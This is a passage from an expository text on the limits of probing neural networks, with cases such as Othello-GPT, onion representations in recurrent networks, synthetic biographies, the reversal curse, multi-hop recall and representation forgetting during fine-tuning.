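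They then silenced the neurons that responded to a particular pattern of discs. For the 48 squares outside the central four-by-four area, the probability of a move fell below 1% of its former value in 7.7% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.76% of positions where another pattern made the same move legal. The effect is specific, but most moves survived it, so other parts of the network must also contribute. Together with the interventions on the residual stream, this is evidence that the network uses the distinction between "mine" and "yours", rather than the labels merely happening to suit a linear probe.

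### Storing order by size

A recurrent network reads a sequence one token at a time and carries everything forward in a single state vector. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, studied networks built from gated recurrent units, which update the state in this way:

new state = (1 − z) × old state + z × candidate

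The candidate is a vector the network computes from the current token and the old state. For each entry of the state, the gate z holds a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of that entry to overwrite.

The task was to read up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and then repeat them in order. Once the network starts repeating, it no longer has access to the original tokens, so the state vector has to hold the whole sequence. Networks with 64 numbers in the state vector repeated 97% of new sequences correctly. The vector therefore contains the sequence even if a probe cannot find it.

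Csordás and colleagues first expected the network to store each position's token in a separate set of directions in its state. To test this, they searched for each position's set, copied its contents from one sequence's state into another's, and checked whether the network then repeated the first sequence's token at that position. This worked nearly always in networks with 1,024 numbers in the state, 91% of the time in those with 512, and never in those with 64.

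They then found that in the largest networks, groups of gates closed sharply at different positions, which froze each token in its own part of the state. In the smallest networks, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each token went into the same entries at a smaller scale than the one before.

A simplified version shows how this can store a sequence. Give every symbol its own direction, and let each position have 0.4 times the scale of the one before it, the ratio in a toy model that Csordás and colleagues built. The sequence c, a, b then becomes

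state = 1 × c + 0.4 × a + 0.16 × b

The strongest symbol is c, so the network outputs c. It then receives c as its next input and subtracts it, which leaves 0.4 × a + 0.16 × b. Now a is the strongest, so the network outputs a next, and then b. Csordás and colleagues call these onion representations, because the network has to peel off each layer to reach the next.

To read the second token, a linear probe would have to give its highest score to a. In this sequence, a has a strength of 0.4, c has a strength of 1, and the 27 symbols not in the sequence have a strength of 0. If the score for a symbol rises with its strength, c scores highest, and if it falls, the missing symbols do. A weighted sum can't give the highest score to a symbol of intermediate strength unless the probe treats some symbols differently from others, which would not help with random sequences.

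The trained networks are less tidy than this, since different entries of the state can shrink at different rates. Csordás and colleagues therefore tested the scheme with an intervention. To replace the token at position j, they added

s(j) × (new − old)

to the state, where "new" and "old" are learned vectors for the two symbols and s(j) is a learned scale that depends on position. In the networks with 64 numbers, this produced the intended sequence 87% of the time. When they fixed the learned settings that let the scale shrink by a constant ratio from one position to the next, it worked only 21% of the time. The intervention alone does not prove that a network stores order by size, because it also worked at least 90% of the time in the larger networks, which had separate directions for each position. In the small networks, however, it worked where the search for separate directions had failed.

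Csordás and colleagues also trained several probes on the network's state after it had finished reading. One, the onion probe, copies the peeling procedure by identifying the strongest symbol, subtracting it at the appropriate scale and repeating. The table gives the percentage of sequences that each probe recovered.

| Numbers in the state | Linear probe | Two-layer probe | Onion probe |
|---|---|---|---|
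| 64 | 1% | 4% | 97% |
| 128 | 31% | 55% | 100% |
| 256 | 89% | 98% | 100% |
| 1,024 | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 64, without feedback | 89% | 95% | 96% |

These scores measure how often a probe recovers the whole sequence, so a probe that always recovered the first token and no others would still score badly. This could be happening in the small networks, because the first token is the strongest and the network's own output layer is linear. The 1% therefore shows that a linear probe can hardly ever recover the whole sequence, but not that every part of the sequence is hidden from it.

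The two-layer probe did little better, although it had been enough to read colour in Othello-GPT. The two-layer probe has to produce all the tokens in one pass, whereas the onion probe uses each token it decodes to find the next. Similarly, a newly trained recurrent network that received its own earlier outputs recovered 98% of the sequences from the 64-number state, but one that did not receive them recovered only 25%. A researcher who followed a failed linear probe with a standard non-linear one would have had two misleading negative results.

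### Wrong labels or a difficult code

The last row of the table is a positive control, the same probe run on a model known to have the knowledge. Csordás and colleagues trained networks of the same size on the same task but did not feed their outputs back to them while they repeated the sequence. Without that feedback, a network cannot peel off one token after another, so it has to store them differently. These networks repeated the sequences perfectly, and a linear probe recovered 89% of them. So a linear probe can read a sequence from 64 numbers, and its failure on the ordinary networks must come from how those networks store the sequence.

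Lack of space may be only part of the reason the small networks use this scheme. Csordás and colleagues point out that giving every symbol at every position its own direction would take roughly 300 directions, which is a lot to fit into 64 numbers, whereas storing order by size needs only 30. But the control networks, which had no feedback, managed with the same 64 numbers, so space cannot explain everything. Feedback makes the peeling possible, and a small state may then make it worthwhile.

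With Othello-GPT, the researchers could keep the linear probe and change the labels. Csordás and colleagues tried something similar by looking for directions that held pairs of neighbouring tokens instead of single tokens, so that c, a, b would become "c then a" and "a then b". The success rate of their interventions rose from 18% to 97% in networks with 256 numbers in the state and from 1% to 54% in those with 128, but stayed at about 1% in those with 64. Looking for pairs thus explained much of what the medium-sized networks were doing but did not help with the small ones.

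The difference between the two kinds of failure depends partly on which labels seem natural. Nanda and colleagues imagine finding a neuron whose activity is the square of the distance between two objects. A researcher looking for distance would call this non-linear, but someone who started from Newton's law of gravity, which uses the squared distance, might call it linear. Researchers can always invent a property that a linear probe will read, such as whether the seventeenth number in the state is positive, but reading it would not tell them which token came third. Relabelling is useful only when they can still answer the original question from the new labels. They can in Othello, because anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert "mine" and "yours" back into black and white.

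It is unclear how common storage by size is outside this task. The networks are small and very simple, and the scheme suits sequences that a network reads back in order but not information it may need to look up at any point. Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers, but they suggest that large language models might still benefit from a similar scheme, because these models have to fit an enormous number of features into a comparatively small residual stream.

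### One feature out of eight

*Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1* (2026), from the AI safety course provider BlueDot, gives a simpler example. A small network reads a short text and predicts eight yes-or-no features, such as whether the text mentions a food or is a question. At one layer, the network represents all but one of the features linearly. Participants have to find the nonlinear feature and explain how the network represents it.

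A linear probe for whether the text mentions a country has an AUROC of 0.49, about chance, on the 64 activations at that layer, while a small non-linear probe reaches 0.99. Both kinds of probe score above 0.99 for each of the other seven features.

Most of the explanation lies along a single direction, close to the one that a linear probe uses for food. Texts that mention a food fall on one side of zero and the rest fall on the other. Texts that mention a country lie close to zero, on either side, and the rest lie further out. Food and country are independent in the data, so the side a text falls on does not help to predict whether it mentions a country. The square of its position along this direction predicts "country" with an AUROC of 0.98, just as x² revealed the class in the earlier example with items at −1, 0 and +1.

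The seven successes were positive controls only for other features, and the network stored "country" in a different way. A researcher could reasonably have treated them as controls for "country" too, because they show that the layer, the texts and the training procedure were suitable for a linear probe. The failure on "country" would then have looked more convincing.

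## Synthetic biographies: facts a model can recite but a probe on the name cannot find

The linear probes of Othello-GPT and the small recurrent networks failed on activations that contained the information. A probe can also fail because the weights store a fact that the probed activations do not carry. To show this, a researcher needs to know what the model learned in training and have another way to get the fact out of it. This is hard with a model trained on the internet, where a correct answer about Marie Curie might come from a biography or from an old quiz question. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided the problem by inventing the facts.

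### A hundred thousand invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li made up 100,000 people, each with a unique name and six attributes: date of birth, city of birth, university, subject studied, employer and city of work. They set the city of work to the location of the employer's headquarters and drew the other attributes at random, so a name gives no clue to any of them. They wrote each person a six-sentence biography, with one sentence per attribute, each drawn from about 50 templates. One biography begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996", and its fifth sentence gives her employer as Meta Platforms. In the basic version, each person has one biography, the attributes always come in the same order, and the name appears only in the first sentence.

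They trained a transformer with 124 million parameters only on these biographies, going through them about 540 times. Given the text of a biography up to an attribute, the model then predicted the attribute's first token correctly more than 99% of the time.

To find out whether the model could also answer questions, the researchers fine-tuned it (continued its training on a new task) with questions and answers about half the people, such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" They then tested it on the other half. Fine-tuning could teach the model what a question looks like and what kind of answer to give, but the answers for the second half appeared only in the biographies.

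The model got 9.7% of these questions right. It got a third of the birth dates right but averaged about 5% on the other five attributes. When each person had five biographies, worded differently and with the sentences shuffled, the same kind of model got 96.6% right. A larger model with 682 million parameters, trained for 1,350 passes on one biography per person, still failed under every fine-tuning setting tested, although full fine-tuning taught it nearly all the answers for the first half.

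### Probing the biography and the name

Allen-Zhu and Li probed the models in two ways before any fine-tuning on questions. In the first, they ran biographies through the frozen model and read its last layer at six tokens, each just before an attribute. At each token, they trained a linear classifier for every attribute, including those that come later in the text. They also trained a small adjustment to the vectors that represent the input tokens, so the probe was nearly but not strictly linear.

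The table shows how often the probe correctly predicted the first token of two attributes in the model trained on one biography per person. The baseline is the score for always guessing the most common answer.

| Probe reads just before the | Employer | City of work |
|---|---|---|
| City of birth | 1.2% | 15.4% |
| University | 1.3% | 14.9% |
| Subject | 2.4% | 13.0% |
| Employer | 99.5% | 69.1% |
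| City of work | – | 100% |
| Baseline | 1.5% | 14.8% |

The probe could not read the employer until the model was about to name it. It could partly read the city of work one sentence early, presumably because the activations there encoded the employer, which determines the city. In the model trained on five varied and shuffled biographies, the same probe predicted every attribute with at least 99.8% accuracy from the first place it read, before the text had given any of them.

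In the other design, the model's input was only a person's full name, and a nearly linear probe read the last layer at the end of the name. Across the different training sets, this probe's accuracy closely followed the fine-tuned model's accuracy on questions.

The first model could complete the sentence about Anya's employer correctly almost every time, so her employer was stored in its weights. But the employer was not represented at her name, and a researcher who probed only the name would have wrongly concluded that the model did not know where anyone worked.

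The probe alone cannot rule out that the name's activations carried the employer at an earlier layer, or in a form the probe could not use. But when Allen-Zhu and Li also allowed small changes to the attention weights inside the network, the probe's accuracy did not rise significantly. Full fine-tuning, which could change every weight in every layer, also did not produce a model that could get from a new name to an employer. The model trained on varied biographies serves as a positive control, because the probe, the people and the network size were all the same.

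### Why the order of the sentences matters

Training adjusts a language model to predict each token from all the tokens before it. In a fixed-order biography, the date of birth, city of birth, university and subject all come before the employer. There are 67,200 possible dates and 200 cities of birth, or 13.4 million combinations for 100,000 people, so fewer than one person in a hundred shares both with anyone else. The model can therefore predict Anya's employer from her other details without using her name. Training also never requires the model to make the employer available at her name, because the date of birth always comes next.

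If this explanation is right, changing the order of the sentences should matter more than changing their wording, and for the employer it did. The probe's accuracy on the employer at the first position was only 5.5% with five rewordings per person in the same order, but 97.0% with five shuffled copies of the same sentences. When any attribute may come first, the model must be able to predict each one from the name. Repeating the full name in every sentence, without shuffling or rewording, raised early accuracy on the employer to about 53%.

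In another test, Allen-Zhu and Li kept the sentences in fixed pairs, such as employer before city of work, and shuffled only the order of the pairs. The probe predicted the second attribute of a pair much better once the text had given the first. The model had again tied one attribute to another instead of to the person.

How a model stores one person's attributes can also depend on what it has learned about other people. Allen-Zhu and Li gave each person a single biography with its facts in random order, and the fine-tuned model answered only 4.4% of questions correctly. They then added 100,000 other people with five varied biographies each, fine-tuned only on questions about the added people, and tested on the original group. Accuracy rose to 86.8%, even though the original group's biographies had not changed, and probes could now recover more of that group's attributes from their names.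 Adding books and Wikipedia articles to a more realistic set of biographies did not have this effect.

It also matters when the model sees the questions. When each person had only one fixed-order biography, a model trained from the start on both the biographies and questions about half the people could answer 86.6% of questions about the rest. So a model can learn the link from name to employer from one biography per person, but it does not learn the link if it trains on biographies alone, and later fine-tuning on questions does not fix this.

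Models that read in both directions have a related problem. Allen-Zhu and Li trained one to fill in hidden words, and it tended to predict a word from its closest neighbour. It could predict "WA" from "Bellevue", for example, so training put little pressure on it to link either place to the person born there.

### Facts that work in one direction

Even in the varied biographies, the name always came before the attributes. A person could look up the employee who was born in Princeton on a given day and works for Meta, but nothing in the training text would have required the model to produce the name from those details.

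Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts about people. In 30 of the facts the name came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of" followed by a film title. In another 30 the description came first. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept the same order. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, did well only on questions that followed the order used in training.

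| Order in training | Questions in the same direction | Questions in the reverse direction |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Given a description, the models assigned the right name no higher a probability than a random name from the training set, and tests on 12 fine-tuned models found no significant difference. But GPT-4 can easily reverse a fact that appears in the prompt, so the difficulty is in retrieving the fact from the weights.

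Berglund and colleagues tentatively suggest that training on "A is B" adds information about B to the representation of A but leaves the representation of B unchanged, because the update only helps predict B from A. They did not train probes, but on this account a probe on "Daphne Barrington" could find the film she directed, while a probe on the film's title would not find her. A researcher who tried only the title would wrongly conclude that the model had never learned who directed the film.

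They saw a similar asymmetry for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time (for example, Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer). When asked about the parents it had named, it could identify the celebrity child only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts per question. This comparison is weaker evidence than the one with invented facts, because GPT-4's training data are secret and OpenAI may have trained it to avoid questions about private individuals. Llama models without such training showed the same pattern.

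In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues report that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens of ordinary text, because most facts are rare. They trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and those models did far better on reversed questions. The training objective also matters. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model trained to fill in gaps in text, reached about 80% on a reversal task on which Llama scored zero. So whether a probe on B finds A depends partly on how the model was trained, even if the training sentences are the same.

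### Answers that arrive too late

Some questions need two facts in sequence. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to get from the song to John Lennon and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for representations of both people inside six models from the Llama and Pythia families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They were particularly interested in cases where a model could correctly answer who performed "Imagine" and who married Lennon, but got the combined question wrong.

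The researchers used Patchscopes instead of training a classifier. Patchscopes copies an activation vector into a second run of the same model, with a prompt that leads the model to describe what the vector represents. If the model starts writing about John Lennon, the researchers count the vector as representing him.

When the five models with 32 to 40 layers answered correctly, Lennon first became readable at "Imagine" around layers 5 to 9, on average. Ono became readable at the last word of the question, "is", around layers 13 to 17, and Lennon became readable there at layers 11 to 18. A researcher reading the last token at layer 8 would therefore usually have found neither name, though Lennon was often already readable at "Imagine".

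Biran and colleagues argue that this sequence explains many of the failures. If a model stores the fact about Lennon's marriage only in its earlier layers, and the information identifying Lennon reaches the last token after those layers, the model can no longer look the fact up. To test this, they copied a vector from a later layer into an earlier one, at the same token, and ran the rest of the model from there. This passed the information about Lennon through the layers that might hold the fact again. In between 32% and 66% of the failures, the model then answered correctly for at least one pair of layers.

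That test is easy to pass, because only one of several hundred pairs has to work. The averages also give only partial support. In four of the six models, Lennon appeared later in failures than in successes, sometimes by very little, and in the other two slightly earlier. Still, the result shows that a model can often reach the right answer without learning anything new.

The cases where the model failed the whole question are the most useful for interpreting a negative result. The model could answer both halves, so it knew the intermediate answer (Ono, in the question about Lennon's wife), but Patchscopes found that answer at the last token in only 33% to 65% of these cases. When the model answered the whole question correctly, Patchscopes found it in 71% to 86%. These higher rates serve as a positive control and show that the technique misses some answers that are present. Most of the difference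 between the two sets of rates probably comes from cases where the model had the fact but had not retrieved it at that token.

The choice of technique also affects which layers seem to carry an answer. A common alternative applies the model's output layer directly to earlier activations and checks which words score highest. In early layers, this method did not rank "Lennon" near the top, though Patchscopes could already recover the name there.

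In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search on questions with up to four steps, using GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. With two steps, they found the same order as Biran and colleagues. But with four steps, the final answer in Llama 3 became readable at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, before the answer to the first step became readable at the subject's name, at layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues think that models recall several likely entities at once and choose among them later. Llama 3 answered only 275 of the four-step questions correctly, and GPT-J only 42. Still, it seems unsafe to assume that an answer always appears at the same depth, even within one model.

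### Looking for the same failures in larger models

Allen-Zhu and Li repeated their main experiment with up to 20 million invented people and a one-billion-parameter model, and got similar results. They cite later work by Jiang and colleagues that confirmed the finding on Llama-7B. Outsiders cannot probe the largest commercial models this way, so the evidence on those models comes from their answers.

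Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first gave each model a passage of about a hundred words leading up to a fact and had it finish the sentence or answer a question about the fact. If the model was right more than half the time on either task, they counted the fact as encoded. They then asked four questions without the passage, two in the original direction and two reversed, and counted the fact as known only if the model got all four right more than half the time.

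By these standards, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25 to 33% when they had to answer immediately. This resembles the result with the invented biographies, where the model could complete a text but not answer a question about it. Part of the gap comes from the strict definition of knowing, which counts a model as not knowing a fact if it fails one question out of four. A passage can also help a model guess, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that a reader could guess.

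When the models wrote out some reasoning before answering, they recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. One plausible reason is that each sentence a model writes becomes a new cue for the next. Reversed questions were harder than direct ones, but not when the model could choose from four options. This fits Berglund and colleagues' account, because one of the options contains the name from which the model learned the fact.

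The training data for the OLMo 2 family of models are public, so researchers can check what a model had the chance to learn. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote multiple-choice questions about people, places and ideas that appeared exactly once in that data. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 53.6% of them correctly, compared with 86.5% for common entities and 25% for guessing. A linear probe on its activations scored 84.3 out of 100 for the rare entities. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model had encoded many of the facts it failed to give.

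This probe predicted whether the model's answer would be right; it did not look for the facts themselves. Ye and colleagues warn against comparing its score directly with the model's accuracy. Even if a model knew half the facts and had no trace of the others, a probe could still use its activations to tell the two groups apart. Their prompting experiment is more persuasive. Putting five worked examples about other things before each question raised accuracy on the rare entities by 9.6 percentage points, but raised it by only 2 to 4 points on questions about events after the training data ended. The examples therefore seem to have helped the model reach some facts it had stored. In the 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy on rare entities started at 68.2% and the examples did not raise it.

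### Is a fact with only one cue a known fact?

One could object that the first biography model does not know where Anya works, because it produces "Meta Platforms" after one particular text and cannot use the fact for anything else. Calderon and colleagues define knowledge similarly, requiring a model to answer across different phrasings and in both directions.

The objection is weak in the other cases. A model that correctly answers "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" can use the fact, even if it cannot recall it when given her name. A model that can say who married John Lennon knows that fact too, even if it fails on a question about the performer of "Imagine". People also depend on cues. Berglund and colleagues point out that most people recite the alphabet more slowly backwards than forwards, although they know of no human case as stark as the zero scores in their experiment.

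The objection is stronger for Anya. If the model works out her employer only from her date of birth and her other details, it may not have linked the employer to her. Changing only the name at the top of her biography could test this. If the model still wrote "Meta Platforms", it would be more accurate to say it had stored a fact about whoever fits those details.

But a fact that only a narrow cue can retrieve would not count as removed. A user who typed Anya's name and the opening words of her biography could probably get the model to recite the rest, including her employer, without teaching it anything. A developer who relied on the failed probe would have missed the fact.

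## Networks fine-tuned on new tasks: telling lost knowledge from moved knowledge

A neural network that has learned one task usually gets much worse at it when trained on another. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and have studied it mainly in image classifiers. In a common set-up, all tasks share the body of the network, which turns an image into a vector of activations, but each task has its own output layer, called a head. Each head is a linear classifier that stops changing once training moves on to the next task.

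An old head is therefore much like an old linear probe, which can fail just because the activations have rotated. If the head's accuracy collapses, the new training may have destroyed the information about the old task or only moved it.

### A network that rotates its activations

Suppose a network represents each photograph as a point (x, y), and a probe classifies the photograph as a cat if x is above zero. Training on a new task then rotates every point 90 degrees anticlockwise, from (x, y) to (−y, x).

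| Photograph | Before | Old probe | After | Old probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 1) | cat | (−1, 1) | dog | cat |
| Cat | (1, −1) | cat | (1, 1) | cat | cat |
| Dog | (−1, 1) | dog | (−1, −1) | dog | dog |
| Dog | (−1, −1) | dog | (1, −1) | cat | dog |

The old probe's score falls from four right answers to two, which is chance level. A probe refitted after the rotation uses the second number instead and gets all four right. A shift can have the same effect as the rotation. If the new training had added 3 to every first number, the old probe would have classified every photograph as a cat.

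Now suppose the new training had set every first number to zero. One cat and one dog would both be at (0, 1), and the other cat and dog would both be at (0, −1). The old probe would again get two right out of four, but so would any new probe, linear or not, because each point would represent both a cat and a dog. The old probe's score alone is not enough to distinguish this loss from the rotation.

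### Refitting the probe

Representational drift is the change during training in how a network represents the same input. Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, proposed a measure of forgetting that ignores harmless drift. They fit the best linear probe they can to the old task before the new training, fit another afterwards, and compare their accuracy on test photographs. Since 2019, other researchers had retrained the last layers of networks that showed forgetting, but Davari and colleagues made the refitted probe a general measure of what the representation had lost.

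In one experiment, researchers divided CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, into ten tasks of ten classes each. After training on the first task, their network classified 82.2% of that task's test photographs correctly. After nine more tasks, its accuracy on the first task had dropped to 20.8%, but a refitted linear probe scored 64.8%.

They also showed that a change in a network's activations is weak evidence that it has lost knowledge. In a network trained on two tasks in turn, earlier researchers had compared each layer's activations before and after the second task, using a similarity score that ignores rotation and uniform scaling and equals 1 for a perfect match. Near the end of the network, the similarity was only 0.31, yet the accuracy of refitted probes there fell only from 80.1% to 79.0%. At the last layer, probe accuracy fell from 85.8% to 80.1%, while the network's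 own accuracy on the old task fell from about 85% to 63.6%. Davari and colleagues concluded that representations often lose far less information than the network's answers suggest.

### What a probe would score anyway

Refitting a probe requires labelled examples of the old task, and the probe can learn the task from them. When Davari and colleagues ran their experiment with more limited training, the network scored 18.6% on the first task immediately after learning it, but a refitted probe scored 39.8% nine tasks later. The network cannot have retained an ability it never showed, so the extra accuracy must have come from the probe's training or from what the later tasks taught the network.

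A probe can succeed on the old task without relying much on what the network learned from it. A network trained to recognise cars and dogs has activations that respond to edges, fur and wheels, and a probe trained on a few hundred labelled images of penguins can probably learn to identify penguins from those activations. Researchers can check for this with control tasks, which test how much a probe learns by itself. Continual learning offers a more direct baseline, because researchers can train a network without the old task and probe it.

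Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, did this with tasks of five image classes each. They first fitted probes to a task before the network had trained on it, and found that the accuracy of these probes rose as the network learned other tasks. They therefore proposed measuring forgetting relative to what the network had gained from the task:

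relative forgetting = (accuracy just after the task − accuracy later) / (accuracy just after the task − accuracy just before it)

Suppose a refitted probe scores 70% before the network trains on a task, 85% just after and 71% at the end. The network has lost 14 of the 15 percentage points it gained from the task, or 93% of the gain, even though 71% looks like good retention. In experiments by Hess and colleagues, the representation lost nearly everything it had gained from a task, just as the network's answers did, except for the first few tasks in the sequence.

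To explain the exceptions, they trained a second network on the same sequence with one task missing, and compared refitted probes on the two networks. Just after the task, the network that had trained on it was ahead by 12 to 23 percentage points, depending on which of nine tasks they left out. By the end of all 19 tasks, its lead was between 0.1 and 2.3 points, too small to distinguish reliably from zero. The network seemed to retain only information from the early tasks that it could have learned equally well from the others.

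The 64.8% in Davari and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that a linear probe can still learn the old task from the activations. But we can't tell how much of that score comes from memory without comparing it to the score from a network that never trained on the task. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) repeated the before-and-after comparison on CIFAR-100 and found that the refitted probe's accuracy soon fell back to its level before the network trained on the task.

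The omission persists in newer work. *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) describes a network whose accuracy on its original task fell to zero, while the accuracy of a refitted probe fell only from 0.616 to 0.468. The paper counts this as 76% retention, which is 0.468 divided by 0.616. That calculation includes as retained any accuracy the probe would have reached on a network never trained on the task.

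In *Feature Forgetting in Continual Representation Learning*, Zhang, Dou and Wu (2022) test networks by fine-tuning them on tasks they have never seen, rather than on old ones. The networks kept getting better at this as training went on. But this test measures how useful the activations are for learning something new, and a network could improve at that while losing everything specific to its old tasks. To observe loss directly, they built artificial tasks that alternated between two known sets of features, so that they could compare the network's weights with the correct ones. The match for each set improved whenever the current task used that set and worsened whenever it did not. The network was therefore losing some of what it had learned, even though it remained a good starting point for new tasks.

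### Mapping the new activations back to the old

If drift resembles a rotation, researchers can also undo it and keep the old probe. Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, ran old-task photographs through an image classifier as it was before and after the new training. They then fitted a linear map

h(old) ≈ W h(new) + b

where h(new) is a photograph's activation vector after the new training and h(old) is its vector before. Training chose W and b to make the squared distance between the two sides as small as possible. In the example with cats and dogs, W would rotate every point by 90 degrees clockwise and b would be zero, and the old probe would then get all four photographs right again.

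They applied the map to test photographs and ran the old probes on the result, which restored most of the accuracy the probes had lost. The map worked better with the training method that caused less forgetting. When the network had trained with Learning without Forgetting, a method that penalises changes in its answers for old tasks, the recovery was nearly complete and stayed that way over a sequence of ten tasks. With ordinary fine-tuning, the map recovered less as the number of later tasks grew. On the simplest benchmark, ordinary fine-tuning had reduced the network's own accuracy on the old task from 93.3% to 66.9%, whereas Learning without Forgetting had hardly changed it.

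Filus and colleagues also checked whether finer detail was lost. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation vector as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each number tends to respond to one visual pattern, such as penguins or brown, furry objects. Many of these patterns seemed to disappear after the new task, and the map restored a large share of them. For the rest, Filus and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict from the new activations whether the old pattern had been present. They found no pattern that was completely lost.

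That last result is weaker than it sounds, because they counted a pattern as lost only if the classifier's F1 score was exactly zero, meaning it never correctly identified a photograph containing the pattern. A classifier that guessed at random would usually score above zero. The scores varied widely between patterns, which fits their more cautious conclusion that the network had partly lost some of them.

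Filus and colleagues also replaced the linear map with a three-layer network, which did slightly worse in most cases. Where it did better, it recovered only one to three more patterns. They infer that the part of the drift that a map can undo is largely linear. If so, a more flexible map had little more to recover. It may also have fitted quirks of the limited set of photographs, which would explain why it often did slightly worse. They allow that a larger non-linear map might recover more, so their result does not show that the network had lost whatever the linear map missed.

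The objection to refitting also applies to the map. The old activations can serve as labels, even though fitting the map requires none. If the old network had placed every cat at one point and every dog at another, a map that learned to reproduce those activations would have learned to tell cats from dogs. It could do this using general features of the new network, even if nothing specific to the old task had survived.

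One answer is to fit the map on some classes and test it on others. *Exemplar-free Continual Representation Learning via Learnable Drift Compensation* (2024) describes such a method, though its purpose is to keep a classifier working, not to test for memory. The method learns a map from old activations to new ones using only photographs from the new task. It then applies the map to the average activation of each old class and assigns a test photograph to the class whose mapped average is nearest. The map is fitted without photographs from the old classes, so it cannot have learned to recognise them.

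The test can give the wrong result even with held-out classes. A network that never trained on penguins may give similar activations to all photographs of penguins because they look alike, so the comparison with such a network is still necessary. The test can also fail when the information survives, if training on cars and trucks moved the activations for penguins differently from those for cars and trucks.

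### Testing a probe on deleted rules

An artificial language avoids the problem of resemblance, because the researcher can make the connections between its parts arbitrary. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, used one with four levels of rules. Each sequence starts as a single symbol, and each level replaces every symbol with a pair of symbols from the level below, which produces 16 tokens. In the main version, each level has 24 symbols, and each symbol has six possible pairs. A random draw assigns the pairs to symbols, and no pair belongs to two symbols.

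Suppose the six pairs for the symbol K are ab, cd, ef, gh, ij and kl. Luo and colleagues trained a small transformer on sequences that used all the rules, then fine-tuned it on sequences that used only half of them, say gh, ij and kl for K. The fine-tuning data left out the deleted rules, here ab, cd and ef, and added nothing new to learn.

At the start of fine-tuning, about half the rules in the model's text had been left out of the new data. This share soon fell to almost zero at every level of the grammar. A developer who looked only at this text would have concluded that the model had forgotten those rules.

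To find out whether it had, Luo and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the symbol behind a stretch of text from the activations at its last token. They trained it only on sequences made with kept rules, so it learned what gh, ij and kl have in common. They then tested it on sequences in which they had replaced the probed pair with a deleted one, such as ab. They trained separate probes on the input and on each layer's output, and reported the best score.

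The probe was not trained on ab, so it cannot have learned from its training that ab stands for K. General features of the network are not much help either, because the draw was random and ab need not resemble gh. If the probe outputs K, the most likely reason is that the network still represents ab as it represents gh, which it can only have learned to do before the fine-tuning.

Long after the model had stopped generating the deleted rules, the probe's accuracy was still close to 100%, compared with about 4% for guessing among 24 symbols. The model could also still use the information the probe detected. Its predictions remained close to the best possible when earlier parts of a sequence contained deleted rules but the next token followed from kept ones. The probe's accuracy and the model's predictions declined only after orders of magnitude more fine-tuning.

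### Why the representation fades so slowly

Luo and colleagues explain the delay by distinguishing two kinds of change in the weights. Training on the new data consistently pushes the model away from generating deleted rules. These changes add up, so after t steps a weight has moved a distance proportional to ηt, where the learning rate η sets the size of each step. The same training doesn't consistently push the model's representation of the deleted rules in any direction. Random differences between batches still move the weights, but these movements partly cancel, so the distance grows only as η√t.

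At learning rate η, a weight needs about D/η steps to travel a distance D under a consistent push, but about (D/η)² steps under random movement. Tripling the learning rate should therefore make the model stop generating deleted rules three times sooner and lose their representation nine times sooner. Results at three learning rates fitted this prediction. In another test, Luo and colleagues changed the training so that it no longer lowered the probability of tokens that were already very improbable. The model's use of the deleted rules then levelled off at a small value, but their representation decayed on the same schedule as before. Penalising movement away from the original weights delayed or prevented the decay without bringing the rules back into the model's output.

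They saw a similar delay in a transformer with 34 million parameters trained on documents mixing English and French. During fine-tuning on English alone, it almost stopped writing French long before step 100, but its representations of French sentences began to deteriorate only after about 100 steps. The gap was much shorter than in the artificial language. They also measured it differently, by comparing the activations for a sentence with those for the same words in a random order. A model that no longer distinguishes the two has probably lost its representation of the sentence. Experiments on code formatting, with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, showed the delay only in some cases.

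### When the probe fails on deleted rules

The probe's accuracy on the deleted rules eventually fell, which has more than one possible explanation. Testing the probe on pairs it wasn't fitted on makes success convincing, but it also means the probe can succeed only if the network represents deleted rules in the same way as kept ones. If ab, cd and ef had moved together to another part of the activations, a probe fitted on gh, ij and kl would miss K even though the network still represented it. A probe fitted on ab and cd and tested on ef could detect this, and it too would not have seen the pair it had to classify.

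Other evidence suggests that the probe's late failure reflects a real loss. The model became worse at predicting what follows a deleted rule at about the time the probe's score fell. Luo and colleagues also retrained the model on the full grammar from different stages of fine-tuning. The model from the stage when it had stopped generating deleted rules but still represented them relearned the rules of the upper three levels much faster than an untrained model learned them. The model from the latest stage was faster than the untrained model only for the topmost rules and slower for all the others.

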